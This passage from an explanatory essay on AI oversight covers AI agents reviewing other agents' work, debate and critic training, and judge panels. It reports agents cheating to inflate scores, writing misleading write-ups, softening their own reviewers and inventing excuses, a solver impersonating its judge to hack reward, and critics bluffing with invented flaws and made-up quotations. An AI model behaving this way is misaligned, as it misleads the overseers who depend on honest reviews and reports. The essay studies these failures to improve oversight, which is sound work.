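Outside experiments, people already use one AI agent to review another's work. In his April 2026 account for Redwood Research, Greenblatt found that a separate reviewer gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told it to be critical and not to trust the write-up. On harder projects, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them to look for that specific kind, but occasionally they were fooled even when he had.

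In one project, several agents worked separately to raise the same score. Greenblatt asked another model to combine their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach plainly cheated, which made its score look much better, but the model didn't clearly point this out. He spent time refining the combined version before discovering this. When he asked the model about cheating, it immediately reported the problem.

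The agents under review could also make the review less strict. When they started their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that led to a milder assessment. If a reviewer noticed missing work, an agent might call it a known limitation or blame a deadline that didn't exist, and reviewers often accepted these explanations.

More reviewing doesn't always solve the problem. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if its agents had already been using regular reviews to decide what to work on. The faults that remain may be the ones a similar reviewer will miss, as with training on reviewers' approval. Reviewers' ratings could also be poorly related to real progress, partly because agents that cheated achieved less but their results looked more impressive.

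He estimates that instructions and reviews he designed for each problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another. He thinks a general-purpose version that didn't rely on his own judgment would have worked less well. These are one person's impressions of demanding projects. He didn't count false alarms, though he mentions that when he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes inferred from the request that there was one, and once repeatedly asked him where it was.

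### What ties the helper to the truth

An AI critic trained on raters' approval has the same incentive to bluff as the model it is checking, so whether it helps depends on what its training rewarded. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, because they trained models on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge and measured the result using problems with known answers.

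One model solved mathematics problems and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted its answer. When it trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. It had learned to write comments pretending to be the judge or a critic, and these comments appeared in about 90% of its answers before training was a third complete. When the researchers also trained a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

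Stable accuracy matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic's reward, however, did not depend directly on the truth. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic got 1 − r. Suppose the solver is right and the critic says so. If all eight of the judge's votes go to the solver, the critic gets nothing. If the critic instead invents a flaw that wins one vote, it gets 1/8. So bluffing raises the critic's expected reward whenever it has any chance of working, just as guessing raises a student's expected score in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

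The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

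Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with rewards based on the correct answers. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so well. One that had to lead the judge to the correct verdict improved slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. A helper can therefore assess a solution correctly and still struggle to convince the evaluator.

Developers could train critics on tasks with known answers, or on work with planted faults, and then use them on tasks without known answers. During training, developers could count both the real faults a critic finds and the ones it invents. As with calibration, a critic that is honest in training might not be honest about work that nobody can check. Developers could also help keep critics honest by requiring every objection to include something the rater can test, such as an input that makes a program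 crash.

Using several different models may also help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate, after instructing some judges to start from a false belief. Panels made up of copies of one model became slightly less accurate during the discussion, going from 50.9% to 48.1%, while panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among the copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, and in the mixed panels the pattern was reversed. Instructing models to believe something false is artificial, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement among copies as independent confirmation.

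| Remedy | What the evaluator gains | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time and web access | Facts to compare with the answer | Recchia and colleagues: 74% right after 20 minutes, no better than accepting every answer | More confidence in wrong answers |
| Raters with relevant training | Expertise | About 12 points more accurate in the pronoun experiment | People who call themselves experts may be no better |
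| Critic | Specific faults to check | Elasky and colleagues: false positive rate down 7 to 10 points in three of five pairs of AI models | Invented faults, and judges who stop checking |
| Debate | The case against each answer | Rahman and colleagues: 70% right, compared with 60% after an adviser who was wrong half the time | Mixed results with AI judges, and critics that learn to bluff |
| AI reviewer | A check of work too long to read | Greenblatt's experience for Redwood Research | Belief in misleading write-ups |

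Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better-trained judges, clearer interfaces or structured discussion will be enough for the hardest work, such as deciding whether a new model is safe. Debate can split a large question into smaller ones, which helps if those are easier to judge. But one of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next, more capable model. Experts could disagree about that even after reading all the experiment's records.

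Someone also has to combine the smaller verdicts. Debate normally breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument, so the conclusion follows if each step holds. A safety assessment combines probabilities instead, and existing forms of debate have no good way to account for the assumptions those probabilities share.
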